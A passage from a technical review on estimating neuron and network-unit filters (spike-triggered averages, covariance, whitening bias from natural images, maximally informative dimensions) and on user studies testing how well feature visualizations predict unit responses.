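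Strong assumptions can greatly reduce the data required. Lazar, Ukani and Zhou (2018), in *Sparse Functional Identification of Complex Cells from Spike Times*, simulated a complex cell whose second-order kernel consisted of two squared filters. The cell added up its input and fired when the total reached a fixed threshold, so each interval between spikes gave one exact equation for the kernel. They then searched the kernels that satisfied all the equations for the one with the smallest sum of eigenvalues, a criterion that favours kernels with few filters.

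This method recovered both filters almost perfectly from 746 spikes. STC recovered almost nothing from the same spikes, and its estimates levelled off at an error of about 2% of the filters' power after almost 40,000. Lazar and colleagues report that the nonlinear input model did about as well as STC. The test favored their own method because the simulated cell had no noise and matched the method's assumptions exactly. Network units are also noiseless, so each response gives an exact equation, but most units are not quadratic.

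In *Spike-Triggered Descent*, Kummer and Banerjee (2020) simulated a neuron that badly violated the STA's assumptions. It fired at a threshold, and each spike inhibited later ones. When they also distorted the input, the STA had an error of 119%, worse than the 100% error of an all-zero filter. Fitting a model with the correct spiking mechanism reduced the error to 8%. An ordinary classifier has no inhibition between successive inputs, but fitting a model with the right mechanism still matters.

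### Clustering the activating inputs

Spike-triggered clustering uses the same subunit structure but estimates the filters by sorting activating inputs into groups and averaging each group separately. It assumes that different activating inputs excite different subunits.

The method is exact if G is exponential:

f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ exp(kⱼ·x)

Multiplying a Gaussian distribution of variance 1 by exp(kⱼ·x) gives another Gaussian of the same shape, centred on kⱼ. The activating inputs therefore form one cloud per subunit, and the centre of each cloud is that subunit's filter. The STA is the overall mean of the clouds, which explains why it blends the filters. To separate them, the analyst proceeds as follows:

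1. Choose a number of subunits and start with random filters.
2. Divide each activating input among the subunits in proportion to wⱼ exp(kⱼ·x).
3. Replace each filter with the average of the inputs assigned to it, weighted by their shares, and update the weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the filters stop changing.

For graded responses, each input also counts in proportion to its response.

The analyst must assume Gaussian noise, non-negative responses and roughly exponential subunits. The analyst must also assume a number of subunits, though predictions on fresh inputs can help to choose it. The clouds also overlap heavily. The clouds for two perpendicular filters of length 1 have centres only 1.4 apart, whereas a typical noise image of 784 pixels lies 28 from the centre of its cloud. Averaging many inputs can still separate the centres, but a unit that noise rarely activates provides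 too few.

### One filter for simple and complex cells

The convolutional model of Nguyen, Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues makes the strongest assumption about the subunits, which is that they all share one filter. The model first applies this filter at every position in the image. It then passes each output z through

G(z) = z if z is positive, and αz otherwise

A two-dimensional Gaussian map determines how much each position counts, and a final N rectifies the weighted sum and raises it to a power.

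The parameter α covers the range from simple to complex cells. We can rewrite G as a mixture of a linear part and an absolute value:

G(z) = ½(1 + α)z + ½(1 − α)|z|

When α is 1, only the linear part remains, and the model becomes an LN model. When α is −1, only the absolute value remains, so the model responds equally to an image and its negative. The fitted α was 0.8 for an example simple cell and −0.12 for an example complex cell.

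The shared filter keeps the model small. The model has 1,583 parameters when the filter covers 15 by 15 pixels at seven time steps. A second-order kernel for the same input, which is 30 by 30 pixels at seven time steps, would have almost 20 million.

Nguyen, Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues fitted the model to 168 neurons from two visual areas of the cat. They trained it on 7,500 photographs and scored its predictions on 1,875 others by squared correlation, which ignores errors in scale and baseline. The model explained an average of 30.2% of the variance in one area and 36.5% in the other. Correcting for the neurons' trial-to-trial variability raised these figures to 46.5% and 53.9%.

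They also tested some of the neurons with moving stripes, which separate simple cells from complex ones. The 21 simple cells had an average score of 44.3%, compared with 21.9% for the eight complex cells. After allowing for response variability, the averages were 55.3% and 41.4%, so noisier responses explain only part of the gap. The fitted α had a correlation of 0.84 with the standard measure from the stripes, although the model was fitted using only photographs. For complex cells, the model predicted responses significantly better than a version with α fixed at 1, which suggests that the nonlinear subunits are useful.

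Scores also depended on the fitting procedure. For 83 neurons with small receptive fields, cropping the images more tightly around the receptive field raised the average score from 15.1% to 33.9%. A low score can therefore result from poor resolution as well as from a nonlinearity missing from the model.

Describing a neuron that is excited by one orientation and inhibited by another takes at least two filters. Surround suppression and contrast normalization also require additional filters. A model of cells in later visual areas would need more layers as well as more filters.

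In a convolutional network, the shared-filter assumption holds exactly within each channel, because the network reuses the same weights at every position. But a unit in the second layer or beyond usually combines many channels, each with its own filter. An analyst can choose the number of filters by looking up the number of channels in the network's architecture, while a physiologist has to guess how many filters to use.

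## Why natural stimuli bias the estimates

The convolutional model of cat neurons learned its filter from photographs, but the proofs behind the spike-triggered average (STA) and spike-triggered covariance (STC) hold only for certain kinds of artificial noise. Physiologists disagree about whether to give up those guarantees in order to use the inputs a neuron normally receives.

### The dispute over inputs

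*Nature Neuroscience* published both sides of the debate over natural stimuli in its December 2005 issue. Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, start from the goal of understanding how neural circuits process the stimuli animals encounter in their environment. They argue that this requires knowing how neurons respond to those stimuli, but that most current ideas come from experiments with simple artificial ones. Sharpee, Rust and Bialek (2004), in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, add the practical reason that white noise drives neurons in the higher sensory areas less effectively than natural stimuli do.

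Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, object to building a model from responses to natural scenes, though they accept that it must eventually predict them. The features of a natural image are correlated in complex and poorly understood ways, so when an image makes a cell fire, the experimenter cannot easily tell which feature was responsible. They list five kinds of mechanism missing from textbook models of V1, including extra filters, contrast gain control and suppression from outside the receptive field. Physiologists discovered all five with synthetic stimuli such as bars and gratings.

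Rust and Movshon also discuss an attempt to model V1 neurons' responses to natural image sequences. The model explained only a small fraction of the response variance, which they blame on its lack of several of these known mechanisms. They argue that nobody has shown a V1 response to natural stimuli that an enlarged model with all of them could not explain. The lack of a counterexample is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they also say that nobody could yet fit the enlarged model to an individual cell.

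They make an exception for neurons in higher areas whose circuitry is unknown, where natural stimuli may be the only way to begin. Deep network units resemble these neurons in that noise often fails to activate them, and classifiers tend to assign noise images to only a few classes. But a network's circuitry is fully known.

### Correlated pixels blur the filter

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. Suppose two pixels each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and a unit responds only to the first. When the first pixel is bright, the second usually is too, so the STA gives them weights of 1 and 0.9.

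For correlated Gaussian inputs with covariance matrix C, the cross-correlation c between input and response is proportional to Cw instead of the filter w. Multiplying by the inverse of C therefore recovers the filter:

w ∝ C⁻¹c

In the example, this restores the weights to 1 and 0. Analysts can get the same result by whitening the inputs (rescaling them to have equal variance in every direction) and then converting the estimated filter back to the original pixels.

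However, dividing by a small variance magnifies sampling error. According to *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions* (Lesica, Ishii and colleagues, 2008), power in natural stimuli falls with frequency f as 1/f^α, with α usually between 1 and 3. If α is 2, stripes with 14 cycles across a 28 by 28 image have 1/196 of the variance of stripes with one cycle. After whitening, the sampling error is about 14 times as large for the fine stripes as for the coarse ones.

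A common remedy is to discard the directions with the least variance. Samengo and Gollisch give, as an example, discarding those below 5% of the largest variance. In one of their simulations, a 1.5% cutoff removed 11 of the 20 input dimensions. Under the spectrum just described, a cutoff at 5% of the variance of the one-cycle stripes would remove stripes finer than about four cycles per image. The estimated filter would then look smooth even if the unit detected fine texture.

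Network units have no trial-to-trial noise, so a linear unit's weights can be recovered from as many linearly independent photographs as there are pixels. If the unit is nonlinear, the part of its response that a linear model cannot fit acts like noise, and whitening amplifies its effect on the estimate in the same way.

### Brightness can hide real filters

Correlations cause a further problem for the STC, even when the inputs are Gaussian. The direction of greatest variance in photographs is roughly overall brightness. Suppose every pixel in a 28 by 28 image has a variance of 1 and every pair of pixels has a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then 392.5 along the brightness direction and 0.5 along every direction perpendicular to it.

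With 10,000 activating inputs, chance shifts the measured variance of brightness by about 5.6, up or down. If a unit tripled the variance along its own filter, that variance would rise only from 0.5 to 1.5. The standard test would miss this filter because it compares the change with the largest changes that chance produces in any direction.

*Spike Triggered Covariance in Strongly Correlated Gaussian Stimuli* (Aljadeff, Segev and colleagues, 2013) demonstrated the problem by simulating neurons that responded to Gaussian noise with the correlations of natural images. The nested test did not solve the problem, because it stops at the first eigenvalue that chance could explain and may never reach a real filter ranked second.

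Whitening the inputs did not help either, because the analyst has to estimate the variances from a finite sample. Errors in those estimates produce new false signals, often in directions that are hard to predict. Discarding low-variance directions helped only when the number kept fell in a narrow range.

Aljadeff and colleagues instead remove the brightness direction from every stimulus and test for significance among the remaining directions. They then restore each filter's brightness component using an analysis of the full stimuli. This improved STC's sensitivity by a factor of ten or more. With the correction, analyzing their simulated neuron even required less data with correlated noise than with white noise.

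The correction was also tested on 22 salamander retinal cells. The uncorrected analysis found no significant filters in a third of them. The corrected analysis found more filters in 21 of the 22, including one cell where the number rose from one to six. Several of those six filters looked like small spots, which probably correspond to subunits within the cell's receptive field.

The problem comes from sampling variation in the stimuli, so it also affects noiseless network units. Subtracting each image's mean brightness before computing the covariance gives much of the benefit of the correction.

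### A filter for something the unit ignores

Whitening removes correlations, but uncorrelated inputs can still depend on each other. That dependence can make the STA point to the wrong pixel, as it did for the earlier unit x₁². A noisier version of that unit shows why whitening doesn't fix the error and why the wrong estimate can still pass a prediction test.

Let s₁ and s₂ be the components of an image along two perpendicular directions. The unit's response is

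r = s₁²

where s₁ is Gaussian with variance 1. In this stimulus ensemble,

s₂ = s₁² − 1 + noise

and the noise is independent with variance 2. The variance of s₁² is also 2, so s₂ has a variance of 4. The relevant covariances are:

- Cov(s₁, s₂) = E[s₁³] = 0
- Cov(r, s₁) = E[s₁³] = 0
- Cov(r, s₂) = Var(s₁²) = 2

Because s₁ and s₂ are uncorrelated, whitening only divides each input's covariance with r by that input's variance. Regression therefore gives s₁ a weight of 0 and s₂ a weight of 2/4 = 0.5, even though s₂ has no effect on the unit's response.

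This spurious filter explains 50% of the response variance and would explain just as much for new inputs from the same ensemble. If s₂ instead varied independently of s₁ with the same variance, the variance explained would be −50%, which is worse than always predicting the mean response.

Adding the negative of every image to the ensemble would fix this example, because s₂ would then be uncorrelated with r, but it doesn't work in general. For a unit that computes s₁³, the same error occurs if s₂ equals s₁³ − 3s₁ plus independent noise, and this relationship is unchanged when both inputs reverse sign.

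Samengo and Gollisch propose a more general way to check which of two sets of directions is relevant. The analyst selects inputs whose components along the supposedly relevant directions fall in a narrow range, then tests whether the response still depends on the other directions. Here, the response barely varies with s₂ among inputs with nearly the same s₁, but it still varies with s₁ among inputs with nearly the same s₂. The data required grows exponentially with the number of directions held fixed. With a network, it is easier to change s₂ directly while holding s₁ constant.

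### How large the bias is for photographs

Sharpee and colleagues measured the bias by simulating a neuron with one filter and a noisy threshold. Its inputs were 30 by 30 patches of photographs. They weighted each patch by the neuron's exact firing probability, so random spiking did not affect the result. After whitening, the estimated filter had an overlap of 0.14 with the true one, an angle of about 82 degrees. When they replaced the photographs with Gaussian noise of the same covariance, whitening recovered the filter.

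For an ensemble that is only slightly non-Gaussian, they derived the error. Suppose the probability of each input is that of a Gaussian distribution multiplied by exp(εH(x)), apart from a normalizing constant, where H describes the departure from the Gaussian shape and ε its size. The whitened estimate is then approximately

constant × w + ε E[(r − s E[r′]) ∇H]

Here s is the output of the true filter, r′ is the slope of the response with respect to s, and the averages are over the Gaussian distribution. The expression in round brackets is the response minus a straight line. The second term is zero if the inputs are Gaussian or if the response is linear, so the bias requires both non-Gaussian inputs and a nonlinear response.

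The simulations were consistent with this. When noise in the neuron was about six times as large as the filter's output, it smoothed the threshold into a nearly straight line, and whitening worked. With less noise, the threshold was sharper and the error grew. Ordinary network units have no such noise, so they are closer to the sharp-threshold case, where the error is larger.

### Which symmetries are enough

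Samengo and Gollisch prove that whitening works for inputs with any elliptic distribution, not just a Gaussian one. An elliptic distribution is a radially symmetric distribution that has been stretched or compressed along perpendicular axes. Whitening reverses this, so the earlier mirror-image argument still applies.

This is also true of the STC if the analyst calculates the eigenvalues of C⁻¹Cₛ, where Cₛ is the covariance of the activating inputs, and looks for those that differ from the shared baseline. The simpler difference Cₛ − C is reliable only for Gaussian inputs.

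One exception matters for image networks. If preprocessing scales every image to the same length, the squares of each image's components add up to the same total. An energy unit's response can then be written as a function of either one direction or all the others. No analysis of responses to such images can determine which description is right. The analyst has to either assume that the smaller subspace is the relevant one or use images of different lengths.

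Photographs do not have an elliptic distribution, partly because their intensities are skewed. Most points in a natural scene are fairly dark and a few are very bright. Lesica and colleagues show that this skew causes bias even when the inputs are uncorrelated. They consider a rectified unit with two inputs and weights of 0.3 and −0.15, a ratio of 1 to −0.5. If the inputs are independent and follow an exponential distribution with its mean subtracted, the STA converges to a ratio of 1 to −0.18. The estimated filter is then 16 degrees away from the true one, and whitening does not correct it because the inputs are already white.

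Their correction gives more weight to rare inputs. They multiply each response by

(average probability of inputs of the same length) / (probability of this input)

which makes the weighted ensemble radially symmetric. A few extremely rare inputs could dominate the result, so they also limit the size of the weights and can leave out the longest inputs.

In recordings from ten salamander retinal cells, the corrected filters predicted responses to new natural stimuli better than filters corrected only for correlations. The correlation between predicted and actual responses was 5% higher on average, and 11% higher than for filters estimated from white noise.

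The stimulus was a sequence of brightness levels with no spatial detail, and the example cell's filter covered only 18 time steps. Lesica and colleagues recovered spatial filters of several hundred pixels in simulations, but the correction worked less well as the number of dimensions grew. It would be far harder to estimate the probability of each 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph.

### Whether the filter or the neuron changes

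Physiologists have often found that models fitted to noise predict responses to natural stimuli poorly, although results for the retina are mixed. *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* describes linear-nonlinear (LN) models fitted separately to white noise and natural movies, and reports that training on each type of stimulus improved predictions. Such an improvement alone does not show that the neuron changed, because biased estimates can also differ between stimulus types.

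Sharpee and colleagues simulated an auditory neuron with a known, fixed filter and presented recordings of English and Russian speech. The two languages gave different spike-triggered averages, and neither matched the true filter. Because the simulated neuron could not adapt, the difference between the averages came entirely from the stimuli.

Some of the apparent change in real neurons may have the same cause. In *A Generalized Linear Model for Estimating Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields*, Calabrese, Schumacher and colleagues (2011) recorded 169 midbrain neurons in zebra finches while the birds heard songs and noise with a similar range of frequencies and modulations. They compared a standard whitening method with a model that also accounted for each neuron's recent spikes and favoured filters with few nonzero weights. The model predicted responses to both song and noise better, and its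 filters differed less between the two.

A linear model with the same constraint favoring few nonzero weights gave nearly identical filters. This suggests that the filters improved mostly because the method controlled sampling noise, not because it modeled the neuron's nonlinearity or spiking better. If so, some of the difference that whitening found between song and noise comes from how whitening handles directions with little variance.

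Other changes reflect real differences in how neurons respond. Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005), in *Cortical sensitivity to visual features in natural scenes*, found that complex cells were markedly more sensitive to the same visual features in natural images than in random stimuli, while simple cells were not. The difference came from the images' phase regularities (the way stripes of different frequencies line up to form structures such as edges), not their power spectra. Gaussian noise with the same correlations as photographs lacks these regularities, so it could not have revealed the effect.

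Context can also move a receptive field. *Origin and functional impact of early nonlinearities in primate retina* added random noise to a disc with one dark half and one bright half, then averaged the noise, weighted by a retinal cell's response. Retinal adaptation raises sensitivity in dark regions, so it should shift the receptive field towards the dark half. The receptive field did shift with the background, as predicted.

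Even the sign of a cell's preference can depend on context. According to *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina*, earlier work found that background brightness can change whether a retinal cell prefers increases or decreases in light. The sign can also change in a network unit that doesn't adapt. In the unit s³ − 3s discussed above, a small increase in s lowers the response when s is between −1 and 1 and raises it outside that range.

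### Searching for the most informative direction

Sharpee and colleagues propose maximally informative dimensions, a method that works with any stimulus ensemble. It searches for the directions that carry the most information about the response, rather than correcting an average.

For a candidate direction v, the analyst calculates z = v·x for every input and makes two histograms. P(z) covers all inputs, and P(z | spike) covers only those that caused a spike. The objective is

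I(v) = Σ P(z | spike) log₂[P(z | spike) / P(z)]

where the sum runs over the histogram's bins. The result is the information, in bits per spike, that a spike carries about z. For graded, non-negative responses, each input can count in proportion to its response.

For the unit s₁² from the spurious-filter example, the information along s₁ is 1.05 bits, more than along any other direction, so the method picks the correct direction, while regression picks s₂. The method works here because its objective compares the activating inputs with the actual ensemble and makes no assumption about the shape of the ensemble or of N.

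The search for a single direction proceeds as follows:

1. Use one of the presented images as the initial v.
2. Compute the two histograms and the gradient of I(v).
3. Search along the gradient for a better v, occasionally accepting a worse one.
4. Make the search slightly less willing to accept worse directions, and return to step 2.

Accepting worse directions helps the search escape local maxima, where every small change reduces the information but a better direction exists elsewhere. A search for two directions at once needs a much slower schedule. Sharpee and colleagues either repeated that schedule four times or made the search more likely to accept worse directions again whenever it settled on a local maximum.

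For the simulated neuron with photographic inputs, the method reached an overlap of 0.92 with the true filter after about 50,000 spikes, an error of 23 degrees. Whitening had an error of 82 degrees without any spiking noise. The gap between the method's overlap and a perfect overlap of 1 is proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of spikes, and is about twice as large with two filters. In the test with speech, the filters estimated from English and Russian almost matched each other and the true filter.

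A direction that captures a lot of information is not necessarily correct. For a simulated complex cell with two filters, the best single direction captured about 60% of the total information, but a random direction was also likely to capture that much because pixels in photographs are strongly correlated. Searching for two directions together raised the share to 90%, about as much as the true pair captured. The plane spanned by the two recovered directions had an overlap of 0.82 with the correct plane.

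If the inputs are correlated and the analyst searches for fewer directions than the unit has filters, the best directions found can lie partly outside the subspace those filters span. Sharpee and colleagues therefore add directions until the set accounts for all the information in the response. They expect the method to be most useful for up to about ten directions, depending on the dimensionality of the stimulus.

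Measuring the total information in a neuron's response requires presenting the same stimuli many times. For a network unit with non-negative responses, one pass through the inputs is enough:

I = E[(f/f̄) log₂(f/f̄)]

An analyst can therefore measure easily how much information a set of filters leaves out.

In *Discriminative Learning of Receptive Fields from Responses to Non-Gaussian Stimulus Ensembles* (2014), Meyer, Diepenbrock and colleagues avoid local maxima by treating the problem as classification. They fit a flat boundary between inputs that cause a spike and inputs that do not, and use the direction perpendicular to the boundary as the filter. Errors on the two groups must count equally overall, because otherwise the far more numerous inputs that cause no spike distort the result. In recordings from gerbils, the method needed less data than the information-based search.

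The method assumes that a unit applies one filter and then a threshold, possibly with noise. A first-layer rectified unit fits this assumption exactly, since it is active only when w·x exceeds a fixed value. An energy unit violates it, because the inputs that activate it most strongly lie on both sides of the inputs that don't activate it.

### Which problems remain in a network

A network unit does not adapt, so if its most informative directions differ between noise and photographs, the analysis probably used too few directions or too little data, or the search stopped at a local maximum. A unit can still be sensitive to a feature only in certain contexts, but that dependence is part of the fixed function it computes.

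The biases caused by correlated and non-Gaussian inputs also apply fully to trained networks. They can arise even when the images are white noise, because an analyst who studies a deep layer separately may treat the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Rectified outputs are never negative, so their distributions are skewed, like those that biased the STA in the retinal example.

Using gradients avoids the spurious filter. For the unit s₁², the gradient is 2s₁ along the first direction and zero along the second at every input, however closely s₁ and s₂ are related in the ensemble. Gradients also address Rust and Movshon's concern about attributing a response to one of several correlated features, because the gradient measures the effect of changing one feature while the others stay fixed.

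An analyst who can observe only a unit's responses can present white noise, Gaussian images with the covariance of photographs, and the photographs themselves. For an LN unit that all three activate, whitening should give the same filter for the first two, apart from sampling error. If those filters differ, the unit needs a more complex model. If only the photographs give a different filter, the unit could still be an LN unit, since Sharpee and colleagues' simulated neuron had a single filter and the whitened estimate was still 82 degrees away from it.

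## Comparing the methods by how well they predict a unit's responses

A filter can point in the wrong direction and still predict responses within the ensemble used to estimate it, as the spurious filter for the unit s₁² did. Predicting responses to other inputs is a stricter test. Filters and kernels are easy to test this way because they give a number for any input. Activation maximization gives only an image and the unit's response to it, so a person has to judge what the image implies about responses to other inputs.

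### Do visualizations and photographs activate the same channels?

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a network processes visualizations the way it processes photographs. It used the class outputs of InceptionV1 because it is obvious what a "cat" output should detect. If a visualization of that output shows what makes the network recognize a cat, it should activate many of the same channels as photographs of cats.

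They picked ten classes at random, made ten visualizations for each, and computed rank correlations between the activations that different images produced in each layer. They then rescaled the results so that a score of 1 means the visualizations resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble each other, and a score of 0 means the visualizations resemble those photographs no more than photographs of other classes do. The visualizations scored about 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and their score rose only in the last third.

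Any unusual image might do badly on this test, so Geirhos and colleagues repeated it with photographs from two other datasets, one of which contains none of the network's 1,000 classes. Two photographs of the same class from these datasets still produced much more similar activations than a visualization and an ordinary photograph did, except in the last few layers.

The rescaling magnifies small differences, because the correlations that define 0 and 1 could be as little as 0.01 apart. The check also covers only class outputs and one method of visualization. It isn't clear that noise would do better, since Borji and Lin found that noise and photographs produced very similar average activity only in the layer just before the decision.

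Anyone who controls a network can also manipulate its visualizations while leaving its behaviour on ordinary images almost unchanged.

### What the highest and lowest responses guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a user could learn from a perfect visualization. Suppose every input component and every response lies between 0 and 1. The user knows which inputs give the highest and lowest responses, and what those responses are. From this, the user must predict the response to every other input, using any method.

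One method always predicts the midpoint between the unit's lowest and highest responses. The true response always lies between these two values, so the prediction is wrong by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a smaller error, even if the user knows that the unit belongs to a trained neural network.

Two units with a single input x are enough to show why:

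f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

f₂(x) = min(1, 2x)

Two units can both give 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so the user may receive identical information about them and then has to make the same predictions for both. If the first unit gives 0 at x = 0.5 and the second gives 1, any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Knowing that the response never falls as x rises doesn't help, because that is true of both units. A small rectified network can compute either function exactly.

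Stronger assumptions help only a little unless they are very restrictive. If the user knows that the function is convex, meaning its graph only bends upwards, the error that no method can rule out drops from half the range to a quarter. A known limit on how fast the response can change also helps if it is low enough. If the unit is a linear function of a single variable, the two extremes determine it completely, since two points fix a straight line.

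The theorem is about the worst input, but a user might care more about the average error. For f₁ and f₂, drawing a straight line from 0 to 1 gives an average error of 0.25 over all values of x, compared with 0.375 for the midpoint guess. But this improvement depends on both units rising gradually. If one unit instead jumps from 0 to 1 just above x = 0 and the other jumps just below x = 1, they have the same extremes but disagree almost everywhere, so the average error for one of them must be close to 0.5 or worse.

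Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how often training produces such units.

### Two linear units with the same maximum

A unit doesn't have to be nonlinear for this problem to arise. Consider two units on the unit square, where x and y both run from 0 to 1:

f(x, y) = 0.9x + 0.1y

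g(x, y) = 0.5x + 0.5y

Both f and g have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 1), and any other pair of positive weights that add up to 1 would give the same extremes. But at (0, 1), f is 0.1 and g is 0.5.

An appendix to *Don't trust your eyes* treats a minimum at (0, 0) as enough to determine a linear unit exactly. These two units are a counterexample, so visualizations do slightly worse here than the paper suggests.

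If a linear unit receives images whose pixels lie between 0 and 1, the image that maximizes its response sets every pixel with a positive weight to 1 and every pixel with a negative weight to 0. We can infer the sign of each weight from this image, but not its size.

Regression on random inputs recovers the weights. A linear unit with two inputs has three unknowns, the two weights and a constant, so its responses to three random points are almost always enough to determine it. The fitted formula correctly predicts the unit's response at (0, 1) and everywhere else.

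This comparison depends on limiting each pixel separately. If the search fixes the length of the input vector, as Erhan and colleagues originally did, the best inputs point along (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), so their directions give the relative weights. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this for linear units, but it does not hold for nonlinear units, because those with different thresholds can share a best input.

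The gradient of f is (0.9, 0.1) at every point of the square, so gradient ascent computes the weights in its first step. But it returns only an image, which does not contain them.

### Kernels under the same standard

Low-order kernels also fail if the standard is the worst possible input. Let s be the output of a filter of length 1 under white noise of variance 1, and compare these two units:

f(x) = s

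g(x) = s + 0.1(s³ − 3s)

The expression in brackets is a third-order Wiener term, so the two units have the same mean response and first-order kernel, and both have a second-order kernel of zero. An analysis that stops at second order cannot distinguish them, however much data it uses. They respond with 1 and 0.8 at s = 1, and with 5 and 16 at s = 5. Replacing 0.1 with a larger number would widen the gap at s = 5 without changing the shared kernels.

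But an analyst can measure how much the kernels miss. On fresh noise, the linear description explains all of the first unit's variance and 94% of the second's, so the analyst can tell that the description leaves out part of the second unit's response and how much that part matters under this noise. The score depends on the noise used. The same description explains only 61% of the second unit's variance if the contrast doubles, and 35% if it triples.

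An average error also limits how often large errors can occur. If a description explains 95% of a unit's variance, as Belrose and Rigg's quadratic fit did for the outputs of a digit classifier, then at most 5% of inputs from that ensemble can have an error larger than one standard deviation of the response. If more did, those errors alone would raise the mean squared error above 5% of the variance. The score doesn't show which inputs have the large errors.

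Measuring a method's average prediction error takes few inputs. If responses and predictions both lie between 0 and 1, testing 10,000 fresh inputs gives the mean squared error to within 0.014 with 95% confidence, whatever the unit computes. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities. For comparison, always predicting 0.5 can give a mean squared error of up to 0.25.

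The guarantee can be true but uninformative. For example, a rectified unit with a threshold of five standard deviations almost never responds to noise, so predicting zero every time would almost certainly get a perfect score on 10,000 noise images while revealing nothing about what the unit detects.

The guarantee comes from the test, so it can apply to any description that yields numbers, not just to kernels. Researchers can score a visualization by using it as a linear filter. In the inception-loop experiments on mice, a visualization used this way predicted responses less accurately than a fitted filter.

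| What the analyst has | What it guarantees for other inputs |
|---|---|
| The inputs with the highest and lowest responses, and those responses | An error of at most half the unit's range |
| The same information about a linear unit with one input | No error |
| A filter or kernels, scored on fresh inputs | A measured average error over that ensemble, which limits how often large errors occur |
| The response and gradient at one input of a rectified network | No error for small enough changes to almost any input |
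| The complete quadratic form of a bilinear unit | No error on any input |

### What people can predict from visualizations

The theorem leaves out what people already know about photographs. Someone who sees dog fur in a visualization can guess that the unit will respond to photographs of dogs, and the guess may well be right. Experiments can measure how much such guesses improve. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the utility of an explanation as

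P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

where people predict the model's behaviour on inputs they have not seen before.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first test of this kind on units inside a network. In each trial, participants saw two photographs, one that activated an InceptionV1 channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the strongly activating one. To help them, the experimenters showed either visualizations of the channel or other photographs from the two extremes of its activation range.

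Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with visualizations and 92% of the time with photographs. Without any reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they saw only one reference image, they scored 65% if it was a visualization and 73% if it was a photograph. They answered 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels that looked especially easy to interpret raised the scores only slightly.

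Visualizations clearly helped, but less than photographs. The photographs had an advantage because the test images came from the same collection and the same ends of the activation range. The comparison is still fair if the goal is to predict how a network will respond to photographs.

Supporters of visualizations could reply that the task didn't test the main strength of visualizations, which is to separate the cause of a response from things that merely accompany it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed an experiment to test this claim. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. One square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the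 copy that activated the channel more.

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Visualizations | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and visualizations | 66% to 67% |

The visualizations therefore helped by about 7 percentage points, and photographs helped just as much. Blurring the photographs everywhere except the most important patch pointed participants directly to the cause, but it didn't help more. Two simple rules that ignore the channel reached 63%: choose the copy in which the main object is more visible, or the one in which the square covers a more uniform area. Even the two lead experimenters, who knew the task thoroughly, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the paid participants.

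The task was hard partly because covering a fixed square is a crude intervention, and activation differed little between the two copies of some photographs. Participants tended to do better when the difference was larger. The small differences may explain why all the scores were low, but they do not support the claim that visualizations show causes better than photographs do.

Both experiments used a network from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the first task to nine networks and 767 units, with more than 130,000 responses. Photographs again helped more than visualizations, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

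The most important result for prediction came from a small change to the test images. The standard task used test photographs from the two extremes of a unit's activation range. For two versions of ResNet-50, the experimenters instead chose test photographs from around the 99th percentile and kept the same reference images. Accuracy fell almost to chance when the reference images were visualizations, and it also dropped sharply when they were photographs. The units' activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top, so there was no sign that the 99th-percentile photographs activated the units for a different reason than the top ones did.

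People had apparently learned something about the images that activate each unit most strongly, but it didn't help them with images that activate the unit slightly less. Most photographs activate a unit much less than that. Lad and colleagues also used only extreme responses when they tested verbal descriptions of monkey neurons.

No method of reading visualizations guarantees a useful prediction, but people can still beat chance. According to Geirhos and colleagues, this may be because a person's habits of interpretation happen to suit a particular unit. For each unit where those habits work, another possible unit has the same visualization and would mislead the same person. People who read visualizations of trained networks may rarely encounter the misleading units, but they have no way to tell when they have.

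Geirhos and colleagues found preliminary evidence about which units people can predict well from visualizations. They ran the gradient search on 84 InceptionV1 units, starting from strongly activating photographs, and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps. People had predicted a unit better when its gradient turned less in the first steps (rank correlation −0.36). A second measure, which compared the search's whole path with a straight line, showed no relationship. If the first result holds up, it would suggest that people do best with units that a single filter also describes well, because the gradient of a linear-nonlinear (LN) unit always lies along the same line.

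### Newer tests

Later work has revised both the visualizations and the tests. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an occlusion experiment with 174 participants and three networks. Both the type of visualization and the network significantly affected how often participants chose correctly. The experiment used class output units, for which a recognizable picture of the class may be enough to choose correctly, so the result is weaker evidence about units in the middle of a network.

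*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) collects photographs that matter to a unit and records how strongly each channel in several layers responds to them. Instead of maximizing the unit's activation, it then adjusts a synthetic image until the image's activations have a similar distribution. For units inside the network, it also gives more weight to the channels that contribute to the unit. Participants in a user study found the results easier to understand than earlier visualizations. The images should also do better on Geirhos and colleagues' layer check, because the method optimizes for something very similar to what the check measures. But the more an image resembles the reference photographs, the less it can show beyond what is already in them.

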